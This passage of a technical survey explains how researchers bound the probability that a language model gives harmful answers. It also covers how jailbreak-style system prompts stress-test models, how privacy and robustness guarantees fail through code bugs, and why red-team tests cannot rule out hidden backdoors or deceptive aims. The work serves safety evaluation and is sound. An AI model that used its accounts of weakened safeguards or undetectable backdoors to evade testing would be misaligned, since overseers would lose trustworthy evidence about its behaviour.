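These averages depend mainly on two of the models, because the other four refused every prompt even without a defence. The attackers hadn't adapted their prompts to the defences, and an attacker who did might do better. The results don't contradict either theorem, since the prompts fall outside the conditions of both.

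## The probability that a language model gives a harmful answer

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a model that refuses a request a thousand times may comply on the next attempt. The harm quantity is then the probability of a harmful answer. It has a definite value once the tester fixes the prompt, the oracle that labels answers harmful, the maximum answer length, and the sampling temperature.

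A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches the maximum length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The harm quantity p is the sum of these products over all answers that the oracle labels harmful.

The temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model starts its answer with "Sorry" 90% of the time and with "Sure" 10% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, and the probability of "Sure" falls to 1.2%. At temperature 0.2, it falls to about 0.002%. The same model can therefore have very different values of p at different temperatures.

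### Why sampling misses rare harm

If p is one in a million, a tester who draws 1,000 answers has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a harmful one. The lower limit of the Clopper-Pearson interval stays at 0 until the tester sees a harmful answer, which would take about a million draws on average.

A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can find a lower bound on p, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, without waiting for sampling to produce one. They can take any harmful answer, however they found it, and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get the probability of that answer. p is at least this large. Each draw produces only one answer, so adding the probabilities of several different harmful answers gives a higher lower bound.

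### A tree of possible answers

All possible answers form a tree. The first branches are the possible first tokens, and each of these splits into the possible second tokens, and so on. One *forward pass*, a single run of the model, gives the probabilities of the branches directly below any point.

In a small example from *BEAVER*, a toy model is asked to list all the files in a folder and answers with a computer command. The oracle labels a command harmful if it contains "rm" (delete), "chmod" (change permissions) or the location of the password file. The first forward pass gives probabilities of 0.60 for "ls", 0.15 for "echo", 0.12 for "rm", 0.05 each for "chmod" and "cat", and 0.03 for an empty answer. The second pass splits the 0.60 for "ls" into 0.36 for "ls -la", 0.18 for stopping at "ls" and 0.06 for "ls -R". The analyst keeps extending the most likely unfinished answer and checking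 the most likely finished one, and stops when everything left has a probability below 0.08, which takes eight forward passes.

| Answer | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ls -la | 0.30 | Harmless |
| ls | 0.18 | Harmless |
| echo ~ | 0.10 | Harmless |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | Harmful |
| Eight smaller branches | 0.33 | Unresolved |

The lower bound on p is the harmful probability, 0.09. The upper bound adds the unresolved probability, which gives 0.42. Neither bound has a confidence level, because the analyst calculated these probabilities instead of estimating them from a sample.

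The analyst can raise the lower bound with less work by counting a whole branch as harmful as soon as "rm" appears, because the command will still contain "rm" whatever comes next. Counting the "rm" and "chmod" branches this way raises the lower bound to 0.17 and saves three forward passes. The analyst can't do the same for harmless answers, because a command that starts with "ls" can still go on to delete something. With this kind of oracle, proving that a model is harmful therefore often takes less work than proving that it is harmless.

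### Searching for harmful branches

Nazeri and colleagues search the tree for harmful branches. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from a model without safety restrictions. They run the tested model on both sets and subtract its average internal activity on the harmless answers from its average on the harmful ones. The difference is a direction that roughly represents harmfulness inside the model. The search then favours branches that are likely and aligned with this direction. When the oracle labels a branch harmful, the search adds that branch's probability to the lower bound and continues.

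The direction that guides the search is only a heuristic. A poor direction can make the search spend time on harmless branches and find less harm, but it can't make the bound false. The lower bound also never falls as the search continues, whereas Clopper-Pearson limits can move up or down as new samples arrive.

The table compares this search with ordinary sampling. Each method had a budget of 1,000 tokens, and at each step the models were limited to their ten most likely tokens.

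| Request | Model | Temperature | Lower bound from search | Upper limit from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.2 | 4 × 10^-19 | 3.8% |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.0 | 4 × 10^-7 | 5.2% |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for peaceful use | Phi-4 | 1.0 | 2 × 10^-14 | 26.4% |
| How to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.4 | 1 × 10^-6 | 10.0% |

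Sampling found no harmful answers in any of these cases, so its lower limit was always 0. The search proves that harmful answers are possible, but its lower bounds are too small to show whether those answers matter in practice. At a rate of 2 × 10^-14, a service that answered this prompt a billion times a day would produce a harmful answer about once in 140 years. The true rate could be that low or as high as 26%. The search gives no upper bound, so the upper limits come from sampling and hold with 95% confidence.

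The search also returns the harmful answers it finds, which developers can use in further training. In one experiment, the search revealed that the model gave harmful answers after the meaningless opening "IAA", which was always among the ten most likely tokens but had a low probability. Random sampling would be very unlikely to reveal this.

### Expanding the likeliest branches first

*BEAVER* applies the procedure from the file-listing example to real models to bound p from both sides. It stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen *tolerance*, or when it reaches its limit on forward passes. To save memory, it ignores very unlikely tokens but counts their probability as unresolved, so the bounds stay sound.

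Expanding the most likely branch first brings every unfinished branch down to a given tolerance in the fewest possible forward passes. A branch is never more likely than the one it grew from, so this order expands only the branches above the tolerance, which any method would have to expand. The interval can still be wide, because the probabilities of the unfinished branches add up. In the file-listing example, each was below 0.08, but together they came to 0.33.

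The experiments cover three tasks and five open-weight models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. The first task's oracle checks answers for any of 3,294 real email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. The second applies rules for detecting insecure C and C++ code. The third uses Detoxify, a classifier that scores text for toxicity. Each task has 300 prompts, each of which combines an ordinary test request with a system prompt written to weaken the model's safeguards. Answers have at most 16 tokens in the email task and at most 32 in the other two.

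The paper bounds the probability of an *acceptable* answer, so the figures below are converted to the probability of a harmful one, p. A prompt counts as risky if p is provably above 10%, safe if p is provably at most 10%, and unresolved otherwise. The baseline draws complete answers at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct answers. The table combines all five models, giving 1,500 cases per task.

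| Task | Risky | Safe | Unresolved | Risky, by sampling | Unresolved, by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 768 | 641 | 91 | 769 | 96 |
| Insecure code | 592 | 214 | 694 | 485 | 889 |
| Toxicity | 969 | 218 | 313 | About 130 | 1,172 |

For toxicity, *BEAVER* proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as sampling did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. The gain was only 1.2-fold for insecure code, and there was none for email addresses. Email answers usually take a few likely forms, which sampling soon finds. Toxic answers have many possible wordings, and each complete answer sampled adds only its own small probability. *BEAVER*'s tree method can count the probability of all answers that share an opening as soon as that opening is toxic.

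However, the baseline is a weak comparison because it has to reach certainty without using statistics. Its budget of 2,500 forward passes is enough to generate about 78 answers of 32 tokens. If 55 of these were toxic, a Clopper-Pearson interval would put p above 59% with 95% confidence, so an ordinary statistical test would easily classify the prompt as risky. The 7.6-fold gain therefore applies to testers who need a proof, since sampling can often detect harm this common if a small chance of error is acceptable.

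The average bounds for toxicity differ greatly between models:

| Model | Average probability of a toxic answer | Same, by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9% to 32% | 0.3% to 35% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21% to 43% | 0.4% to 45% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% to 99.6% | 2% to 99.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68% to 97% | 5% to 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% to 98% | 3% to 99% |

On these prompts, the two Qwen3 models are certainly less toxic than the other three, regardless of how the unresolved branches turn out. The two Qwen3 intervals overlap, so the test can't rank those models against each other. The sampling baseline can't rank any of the five.

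*BEAVER* also compares its likeliest-first expansion with its own reimplementation of Nazeri and colleagues' harm search. Of 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, likeliest-first expansion proved 47 risky and the harm search proved 20. But the comparison used the 10% threshold, which suits a method that starts with common answers. With a tolerance of 0.001, likeliest-first expansion never explores below a branch with a probability of one in a million, which is the kind of branch the harm search was designed for.

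### Why long answers are harder

Almost half of the insecure-code cases remained unresolved, even though the answers had at most 32 tokens. Longer answers are much harder to resolve because the probability of any one answer shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole answer is 3.4% after 32 tokens, less than 0.1% after 66 and about 2 × 10^-14 after 300. With a tolerance of 0.001, the method would never reach the end of the 300-token answer, so it could never confirm that the answer is harmless.

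A lower tolerance resolves more prompts but requires more computation. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the number of unresolved prompts from 176 to 99 out of 300, and raised the average number of forward passes per prompt from 219 to 6,126. Each tenfold reduction in tolerance multiplied the number of forward passes by five to seven in these tests. If that continued, a tolerance of 10^-14 would take tens of billions of forward passes for one prompt. At a tolerance of 0.001, a prompt in the code or toxicity test took about two minutes.

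The same problem occurs with refusals. In a separate toxicity test of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before answering, 301 of 500 reasoning texts contained a decision to refuse. The verifier could prove the answer that followed safe in only one of these cases. A model can word a refusal in many ways, and each wording was too unlikely for the verifier to reach.

The length limit can also hide harm. Nazeri and colleagues found an answer about bank robbery that begins with more than 32 tokens of warnings about crime and its consequences before describing methods. With a 32-token limit, the oracle would receive only the warnings. An upper bound for short answers therefore doesn't apply to a chatbot that writes several paragraphs.

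The bounds also apply only to the temperature and other sampling settings used in the test. The main experiments used temperature 1. When Qwen3-4B always output its most likely token instead, every prompt had exactly one answer, so none remained unresolved. On the toxicity task, risky prompts fell from 52 to 31, and safe ones rose from 144 to 269.

Even with fixed settings, the software that ran the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. Between two identical runs, three to six of the 300 prompts changed category. The theorem assumes exact probabilities, so a result very close to the 10% threshold is less certain than the proof implies.

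### From one prompt to many

A bound on the probability of a harmful answer to one prompt doesn't show how a model behaves on other prompts. Testers can draw prompts at random from a defined collection, bound this probability for each one, and use statistics to generalise to the whole collection.

*BEAVER* estimates the share of prompts that are risky. For Llama-3.3-70B on toxicity, 279 of the 300 prompts were provably risky, so with 95% confidence at least 89.5% of the collection is risky. For Qwen3-4B, 54 were provably risky, which gives an interval of 13.8% to 22.8% for the share of the collection that the verifier would prove risky. Another 104 prompts were unresolved and might all be risky. Counting them raises the upper limit to about 58%, so between 14% and 58% of the collection is risky.

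The toxicity collection pairs 50 requests with generated system prompts, giving 5,000 combinations. The result applies to these combinations and not to everything users might ask.

*Lumos* is a programming language for defining collections of prompts. A tester writes a short program that assembles random prompts from parts, such as a jailbreak with extra instructions inserted between its sentences. In one experiment, the programs drew 50 prompts for each of ten email requests, and the tree-based verifier checked each one. The experiment then bounded the *average* probability of a leak, which differs from the share of risky prompts. If a tenth of prompts always cause a leak and the rest never do, both the average and the share of risky prompts are 10%. If every prompt causes a leak 10.1% of the time, the average is almost the same, but all the prompts are risky.

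Averaged over the ten requests, the probability of a leak was between 10% and 61% for Llama 3.2 3B and between 24% and 48% for Qwen3-4B. Much of this width comes from the small number of prompts. With 50 prompts, the statistical method (empirical Bernstein) adds a margin of at least 21 percentage points on each side, even if every prompt gives the same result. The interval can still be narrower than 42 points because it is cut off at 0% and 100%. More prompts would narrow these intervals, even if the verifier resolved no more of each tree.

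Drawing one answer per prompt gave a much lower result, between 1% and 6% for both models. *Lumos* attributes the difference to the models' default settings, which the sampled answers used. Missed rare answers can't explain the difference, because one random answer per prompt gives the right average if the sampling settings are the same. The default settings may not fully explain it either. In the verifier developers' own email test, changing the settings changed the category of at most six of 300 prompts for Qwen3-4B, although that test used different prompts.

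### A limit that holds for every prompt

An attacker chooses the worst prompt available, and neither the average probability of a harmful answer across prompts nor the share of risky prompts limits the probability for that prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove an upper bound on the probability that a chatbot with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions, gives any particular off-topic answer. The bound holds for every possible prompt.

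Their system, VALID, adds a small *guide* model that has trained only on text about the permitted topic. The guide never sees the user's prompt. It only calculates how likely an answer would be as a piece of text on that topic. The system handles a prompt in four steps:

1. The main model writes an answer y with N tokens.
2. The system calculates L(y), the probability that the main model gives y in response to the prompt, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives y without any prompt.
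3. If L(y) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), the user receives the answer. The developer chooses the number k.
4. Otherwise the system discards the answer and tries again. After T failed attempts it declines to answer.

For every prompt, the probability that the user receives y is then at most

T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

In a single attempt, the main model produces y with probability L(y). The user never receives y if L(y) is above the limit in step 3, so y can reach the user only when L(y) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Adding up T attempts proves the formula. The formula doesn't include the prompt, so no jailbreak can raise the bound. The method adapts the copyright protection of Vyas, Kakade and Barak, which compares a model with a "safe" one, but their safe model also sees the prompt.

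Suppose k is 5, T is 1, and an attacker's prompt makes the main model give each token of a 20-token answer a probability of one half.

| | Medical answer | Advice on tax fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Main model's probability per token | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Guide's probability per token | 1/8 | 1/1,024 |
| Ratio per token (at most 32 allowed) | 4 | 512 |
| Outcome | User receives it | System discards it |
| Limit for the whole answer | 2^40, vacuous | 2^-100 |

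The limit on the medical answer is intentionally vacuous because the developer wants the chatbot to give that answer. To get the tax advice past the check, the attacker would need a prompt that makes the main model *less* likely to write it, with an average probability of at most 1/32 per token. The main model would then produce the full answer with probability at most 2^-100.

The medical experiment used Llama-3-8B as the main model and a guide with 184 million parameters. Emde and colleagues tested the limits on off-topic answers from a general question-answering dataset. When they set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of medical answers, the limit was below 10^-10 for 95% of the off-topic ones. To bring the limit below 10^-5 for every off-topic answer in the dataset, the system had to reject 15% of medical answers.

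They also measured how much the limit lowered the score on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions. The main model alone scored 73.4%. When a correct answer counted only if the system also accepted the question's reference answer, the score was 66.7% with a limit of 10^-5 and 47.7% with a limit of 10^-10.

The limit applies to each off-topic answer separately, not to all of them together. If 100,000 different texts explain the same fraud and each has a limit of 10^-5, the limits add up to 1, which rules nothing out. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10^-9 for a service that handles ten requests a second, where one forbidden answer a year is acceptable. That is strict enough for a single text, which would appear at most about 0.3 times a year, but a list of 1,000 forbidden texts could produce up to about 300 appearances a year.

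Nobody can list every forbidden answer, so the researchers checked the limit on a finite dataset. A developer can use the formula to calculate the limit for a new answer, but it may be higher than the limit for any answer in the dataset.

The guide also makes errors because it rates answers without the prompt. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns and a bad one to a question about how often to shower, but a guide trained on tax advice would rate it the same in both cases. The guide also captures little of a text's meaning, so it may rate correct medical advice and its opposite as equally typical medical text. The method can therefore keep a chatbot on its subject but can't make its advice safe.

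### When the oracle is wrong

All the other bounds in this section depend on an oracle to label answers as harmful or harmless. If the oracle makes mistakes, a bound can be correct for the answers the oracle labels harmful but wrong for the answers that really are harmful. A lower bound can be too high if the oracle labels harmless answers as harmful, while an upper bound can be too low if the oracle misses harmful ones.

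| Oracle's mistake | Lower bound on real harm | Upper bound on real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Labels harmless answers harmful | May be too high | Still valid |
| Misses harmful answers | Still valid | May be too low |
| Makes both mistakes | May be too high | May be too low |

In the file-listing example, the oracle accepted "echo ~", which prints the location of the user's home folder. If the developer considers that a leak, the oracle has missed a harmful answer that has a probability of 0.10. The lower bound of 0.09 is still valid but can be raised to 0.19. The upper bound of 0.42 is no longer safe to use and must be raised to 0.52.

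The smallest lower bounds are the most sensitive to false alarms. In a test about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, Nazeri and colleagues' oracle labelled an answer harmful if it mentioned any of three software tools, including Scapy, a general tool for working with network traffic. The highest lower bound in that test was 4 × 10^-8, and a few harmless answers that mention Scapy could account for all of it.

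When an oracle has an adjustable threshold, each setting defines a different measure of harm. An earlier experiment with the tree-based verifier varied the score at which Detoxify labels a text toxic. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201 out of 318. Qwen3-4B had no risky prompts at any setting.

An analyst who stops at a harmful opening also assumes that nothing later in the answer can make it harmless. This holds for a list of forbidden words, but not for a rule that every answer must include a warning, because a later sentence can supply one. Under such a rule, stopping early can make the lower bound too high even though the oracle labels every complete answer correctly. For toxicity, *BEAVER* avoids the problem by defining an answer as toxic if any opening part of it is. An answer that quotes an insult to condemn it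 may then count as toxic.

Incomplete text can also make the oracle miss harm. In the test of models that write out their reasoning, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking drafted code that passed the security check in 164 cases, but in 80 of them its final answer was provably risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft passed because it stopped before the insecure line, not because the model had planned to write something safer.

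People can check some of the oracle's decisions by reading the answers. To check a lower bound, they need to read only the answers and openings that count towards it. To check an upper bound, they need to read every answer the oracle accepted, but likeliest-first expansion keeps that number manageable. With a tolerance of 0.001, each accepted answer has a probability above 0.001, so each prompt has fewer than 1,000 of them.

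## When an attack exceeds a proven limit

A valid attack can't demonstrate more harm than a valid proof allows. Suppose someone reports 2.3 units of extra heat from the heater whose proven maximum is 2. They may have misread the thermometer, or pushed a sensor further than the threat model permits. If they did neither, the proof contains a mistake, or the heater's program doesn't compute the formula the proof covers.

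A privacy audit can also exceed a proven limit by chance. At 95% confidence, this can happen up to 5% of the time when the limit is correct, so a hundred audits of correct programs could produce about five false alarms. An auditor who wants to refute a published guarantee therefore needs a much higher confidence level. Even a weak attack can expose an error if it exceeds the stated limit, though it may reveal little about the true leakage.

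### A limit of 0.21 and an attack at 2.79

In 2022 Stevens and colleagues published backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. A network trained with their code classified MNIST digits with 98.9% accuracy at a stated ε of 0.21, far better than earlier methods.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited this code. They gave one image of a digit a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in the corner, then trained 100,000 networks with the image and 100,000 without it. Their attack classified the image as present for 4,922 networks in the first group and 174 in the second. After allowing for chance, the true positive rate was at least 4.49% and the false positive rate at most 0.274%, so ε was at least 2.79. The claimed ε of 0.21 would let one record make an outcome at most 1.23 times as likely, but the attack showed a ratio of about 16. If the claimed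 limit were correct, the probability of such a result would be below one in ten billion. Training a thousand networks, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim at 99% confidence.

The code miscalculated the noise, which has to match the largest change that one example can cause. The training software averaged the losses over each batch of 4,096 examples, which divided each example's error signal by 4,096 before the code clipped it. The clipping limit therefore already applied to the divided signal, but the code also divided the limit by 4,096 when it calculated the noise. This made the noise 4,096 times too small. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began increasing the noise.

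Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They recommend checking that the gradient of a batch of B examples is no longer than B × s, where s is the most that one example can change the batch's gradient. This simple check needs no extra training, and the original code failed it.

### Shuffled batches

Many developers shuffle their data and cut it into equal batches, but quote the ε that the standard proof gives for independent sampling.

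*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) shows how far off a privacy limit can be when it is proven for independent sampling but applied to shuffled batches. Suppose Alice's record adds 1 to the sum for its batch, and every other record subtracts 1. In a shuffled batch of fixed size, Alice's record takes the place of another, so the sum is 2 higher than in the other batches. If a blank replaces her record, the sum is only 1 higher. With independent sampling, her record joins a batch without displacing another, so it raises the sum by only 1.

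This difference matters because the attacker has to find the unusual batch among many noisy ones. With 10,000 batches and a noise multiplier of 0.5, noise alone raises about 230 of the sums by 1 or more, but on average fewer than one by 2 or more. For one pass through the data at these settings and δ = 10^-6, the proof for independent sampling gives an ε below 1.96. With shuffling, ε is above 10.99, almost the same as with no shuffling. Chua and colleagues calculated this lower bound for a worst-case dataset without training any networks. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to many passes and describes a practical way to sample independently from large datasets.

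*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) tested 101 combinations of settings from two published projects. De and colleagues said they shuffled their data but quoted the limit for independent sampling. Li and colleagues didn't mention shuffling, but their code used a default data loader that shuffles. In about two-thirds of the settings, the audited ε was substantially above the limit for independent sampling. The table gives four of these.

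| Training data | Stated ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|
| Places-365 (photographs) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| SST-2 (text) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| MNLI (text) | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The small excess for CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence than the others, because the auditors chose the attack's threshold using the same runs that produced the result. These audits simulated training with an attacker who chooses every gradient. They refute the stated ε, which must hold against such an attacker, but they don't show that the published models leak this much about real records.

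The auditors also trained real networks on pictures of clothing, with an attacker who inserts only one gradient per batch. For a stated ε of 1 and batches of 100, the audited ε was 3.46. Another common variant splits the data into batches, then shuffles only their order. In a simulation with a stated ε of 0.1, this variant raised the audited ε from 0.09 to 1.00.

### Dividing by the number of records

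DP-SGD adds noise to a batch's gradients, then usually divides the result by the batch size. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, argue that this division can make the usual limit false. They audited four published training methods and found leakage above the stated guarantee in all four. Three of the methods were built on Opacus, Meta's library for private training.

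There is an obvious objection. Differential privacy survives any later processing of the output, and anyone can divide a published number by a constant. Chua and colleagues accordingly treat the divisor as part of the learning rate, the number that sets the size of each training step. The objection is correct if the divisor is the same for both neighbouring datasets. But if neighbouring datasets differ by an added record, the divisor may depend on that record. With N records and a sampling probability of q, the code may use any of three divisors:

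| Divisor | When adding a record changes it |
|---|---|
| Expected batch size, Nq | Always |
| Actual batch size | When the batch includes the added record |
| Nq, rounded down | When Nq reaches the next whole number |

With the first divisor, going from four records to five shrinks the noise by a fifth. An attacker couldn't detect this from a single noisy number, but a network with 20,000 weights provides 20,000 of them, enough to estimate their spread to within about 0.5%. With 60,000 records, adding one changes the noise by only 1 part in 60,000. From a single step of a network with 1.5 million weights, an attacker can estimate the spread to about 1 part in 1,700, which is far too coarse to detect the change, although the evidence builds up over many steps.

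The third divisor, which recent versions of Opacus use, rarely changes. If q is 0.005, it changes only once for every 200 records added, for example when the dataset grows from 140,199 records to 140,200.

With the first and third divisors, the extra leakage is only the size of the dataset. This identifies Alice's record only to an attacker who knows all other records but not how many there are in total. If the developer treats the size as public and defines neighbouring datasets by replacing a record, these divisors stay the same and the objection holds. The same code can therefore violate one definition of differential privacy and satisfy another.

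The audits used datasets of four and five images and covered only one training step. Wang and colleagues also moved the three Opacus-based methods to a version of the library that matched the published descriptions, because the released code used other versions. In a separate audit, they tested one method with its original version of Opacus, using three and four images and a q of one half, so the divisor doubled from 1 to 2. They again found a violation.

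Differential privacy has to hold for tiny datasets too, so these results refute the stated guarantee under the add-or-remove definition. They are poor evidence about how much a model trained on 60,000 images leaks. For datasets of that size, the researchers show that their own proof can't establish the stated limit, but the leakage may still be within it.

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, found the same problem in Opacus by inspecting the program as it runs. Their tool runs the code on two neighbouring datasets with identical random numbers and makes every noisy step return the same output both times, so any remaining difference between the runs must come from the private data. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noisy step differ by more than the code declares. This identifies the step at fault, while an ordinary audit shows only that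 something is wrong.

An audit of 12 differential privacy libraries found 13 violations. In the SmartNoise library, for example, the code made a copy of the data with extreme values removed, then did its calculation on the original. The audit also found an accounting formula with a missing logarithm, which made the stated ε higher than necessary. That error didn't harm privacy, but it shows that an unexpectedly wide gap between the lower and upper bounds can also indicate a bug.

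### Rounding errors in robustness certificates

Certificates for classifiers can fail because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a classifier answers "cat" whenever 3x − 1 is positive. The certificate for the input x = 1 fails as follows:

1. The score is 2, and the answer changes at x = 1/3. The true radius is therefore 2/3, or 0.6666…
2. The computer rounds the radius to 0.667, which is slightly too large.
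3. An attacker moves x by 0.667, to 0.333.
4. The score is now 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, so the classifier no longer answers "cat", although the certificate ruled this out.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for such failures at the edge of the certified radius. They measured the size of each change to an input in two ways. The ordinary calculation can round a distance down, so an input that seems to lie inside the radius may be just outside it. The strict calculation always rounds the distance up. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, although it should never have done so.

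| Classifier | Certificate | Success, ordinary distance | Success, strict distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | Exact formula | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers for digits, highest of 45 | Exact formula | 23.2% | 0.16% |
| Small network, digits 0 and 1 | β-CROWN | 2.6% | Not tested |
| Small network, all digits | Mixed-integer solver | 15.8% | Not tested |

Only the strict results are definitely counterexamples. Some of the neural network failures may come from the distance calculation rather than the certificate.

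The overshoot is often too small to help an attacker, sometimes appearing only in the thirteenth decimal place. But subtracting a fixed margin from every radius isn't a sound solution, because the error grows with the size of the numbers and the length of the calculation. Jin and colleagues report that they could construct a linear classifier that is open to attack even after subtracting 0.1. They instead calculate an interval that must contain the true radius and certify only its lower end. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero by both measures.

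Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found similar counterexamples for two neural network verifiers. They adjusted an image's brightness until it was only just certifiable, then looked for a permitted change that changed the network's answer.

A correct certificate can still fail if the deployed classifier rounds its calculations. In the three-digit example, rounding the radius down to 0.666 makes the certificate true for the exact formula. At x = 0.334, the exact score is 0.002, so the answer should be "cat". But the computer rounds 3 × 0.334 from 1.002 to 1.00, gets a score of 0, and gives a different answer.

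Szász and colleagues exploited this problem with their hidden behaviours. A verifier using perfect arithmetic wouldn't solve it, because its proof would still be about the exact network and not the deployed one. Parallel hardware may also add numbers in a different order on each run, which can change the rounding, so a sound verifier would have to cover every order that could occur. Fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on its rounding error, may make this easier.

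### What a clean audit shows

An audit result below the stated limit is consistent with a correct proof and correct code, but it doesn't confirm either. Annamalai and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who inserts only the target's gradient. This attacker's audited ε was below the stated one in every setting, even where stronger attackers had shown the claim to be false. In another test, with batches of 1,000, the stronger attacker who inserts one gradient per batch got an audited ε of 0.96, close to the stated ε of 1, even though the proof didn't apply because the code shuffled its data.

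Robustness tests can miss errors in the same way. According to Jin and colleagues, standard attacks such as PGD can't find violations in the thirteenth decimal place, so a certificate can pass those attacks and still be false.

The value of a clean result depends on whether the audit would have detected an error. With 1,000 runs in each condition, an audit's lower bound on ε can't exceed 5.6, so it could never refute a stated ε of 8, even if the code added no noise. Errors can also go undetected when the stated ε is lower. Some of Jagielski and colleagues' audits of networks trained without noise wouldn't have refuted a stated ε of 1. Auditors can test for this weakness by deliberately removing the noise and checking whether their audit detects its absence.

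## Safety claims that rest on attacks alone

When a privacy audit finds little leakage, a proof also supports the privacy claim. For many claims about language models, the only evidence is that testers tried to cause harm and failed. The table lists four such claims and the main condition for a two-sided claim that each one fails to meet.

| Claim | Harm quantity | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|
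| No jailbreak works | Highest probability of a harmful answer that any prompt can produce | A defined set of attacks |
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Best result that anyone could get from it on a dangerous task | A defined set of attacks |
| The model has no hidden backdoor | Most harm that a secret trigger can cause | A feasible proof |
| The model has no deceptive aims | None agreed | A defined quantity |

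Developers who claim that a model resists jailbreaks rarely say which prompts the claim covers. Existing proofs cover sets such as prompts with a short added suffix, which leave out most rephrased requests.

A capability test depends on *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Testers can write better prompts, add tools, allow more attempts or train the model further. Other people may invent better methods after the model's release, so the set of attacks can keep growing.

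It may not be possible to prove that a model has no backdoor trigger, even when the quantity being measured and the possible triggers are clearly defined. Testers can count lies or acts of sabotage, but a model could have deceptive aims without acting on them during a test.

### What 520 clean answers show

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful answers should change a tester's beliefs. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts of a certain kind. The tester sends 520 of these prompts, the number in AdvBench, and gets no harmful answers.

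- At a rate of 0.1%, the probability of this result is 0.999^520, or 59.4%.
- At a rate of 0.05%, it is 0.9995^520, or 77.1%.

The ratio is 0.594/0.771, or 0.77. A tester who considered both rates equally likely should now put the odds of the higher one at 0.77 to 1, which lowers its probability from 50% to 43.5%. A single harmful answer would have multiplied the odds by 1.54 and raised that probability to 61%.

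The factor depends on which rates the tester compares. For a rate of 0.1% against a rate of zero, it is 0.59, which is the strongest evidence this clean result can give against 0.1%. For 1% against 0.5%, it is 0.073, which lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. Even one harmful answer among the 520 would favour 0.5% over 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce about five.

If all 520 answers on AdvBench are clean, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57%. This result rules out a rate of 1 in 100 on similar prompts, but it barely helps to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. The next table shows how many clean answers are needed to reduce the odds of a given harm rate relative to one half as high.

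| Higher rate | Odds fall 2-fold | Odds fall 10-fold | Odds fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is safe, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs the figures in the last column. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts.

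### Why a failed attack needs a control

A failed attack is informative only if the same attack would probably have succeeded on a dangerous model and failed on an acceptable one. Kaur calls this *discrimination* and illustrates it with invented success rates for a whole attack campaign.

| Success on a dangerous model | Success on an acceptable model | Factor by which one failure changes the odds of danger |
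|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 |

The factor is the probability that a campaign fails on a dangerous model divided by the probability that it fails on an acceptable one, so the first row is 0.1/0.9. Matching that factor with single prompts that succeed 0.1% of the time on dangerous models and 0.05% on acceptable ones would take about 4,400 clean answers. All three campaigns have the same success rate on dangerous models, but a failure in the third is no evidence of safety because it is equally likely on both kinds of model.

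An attack on an acceptable model can be scored as a success if, for example, the judge counts useless answers as harmful. When an attack distinguishes poorly between acceptable and unacceptable models, only the evidence from its failures is weaker, because a success that others can check still gives a lower bound.

Testers can estimate the first success rate by attacking controls, which are models they know have the capability. This resembles removing the noise from a private training program to see whether an audit detects the change. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. Even success on ten out of ten controls would show, with 95% confidence, only that the attack works on at least 74% of such models. The rate on acceptable models is even harder to estimate, because testers first need models they know are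 acceptable.

### When 520 prompts are not 520 trials

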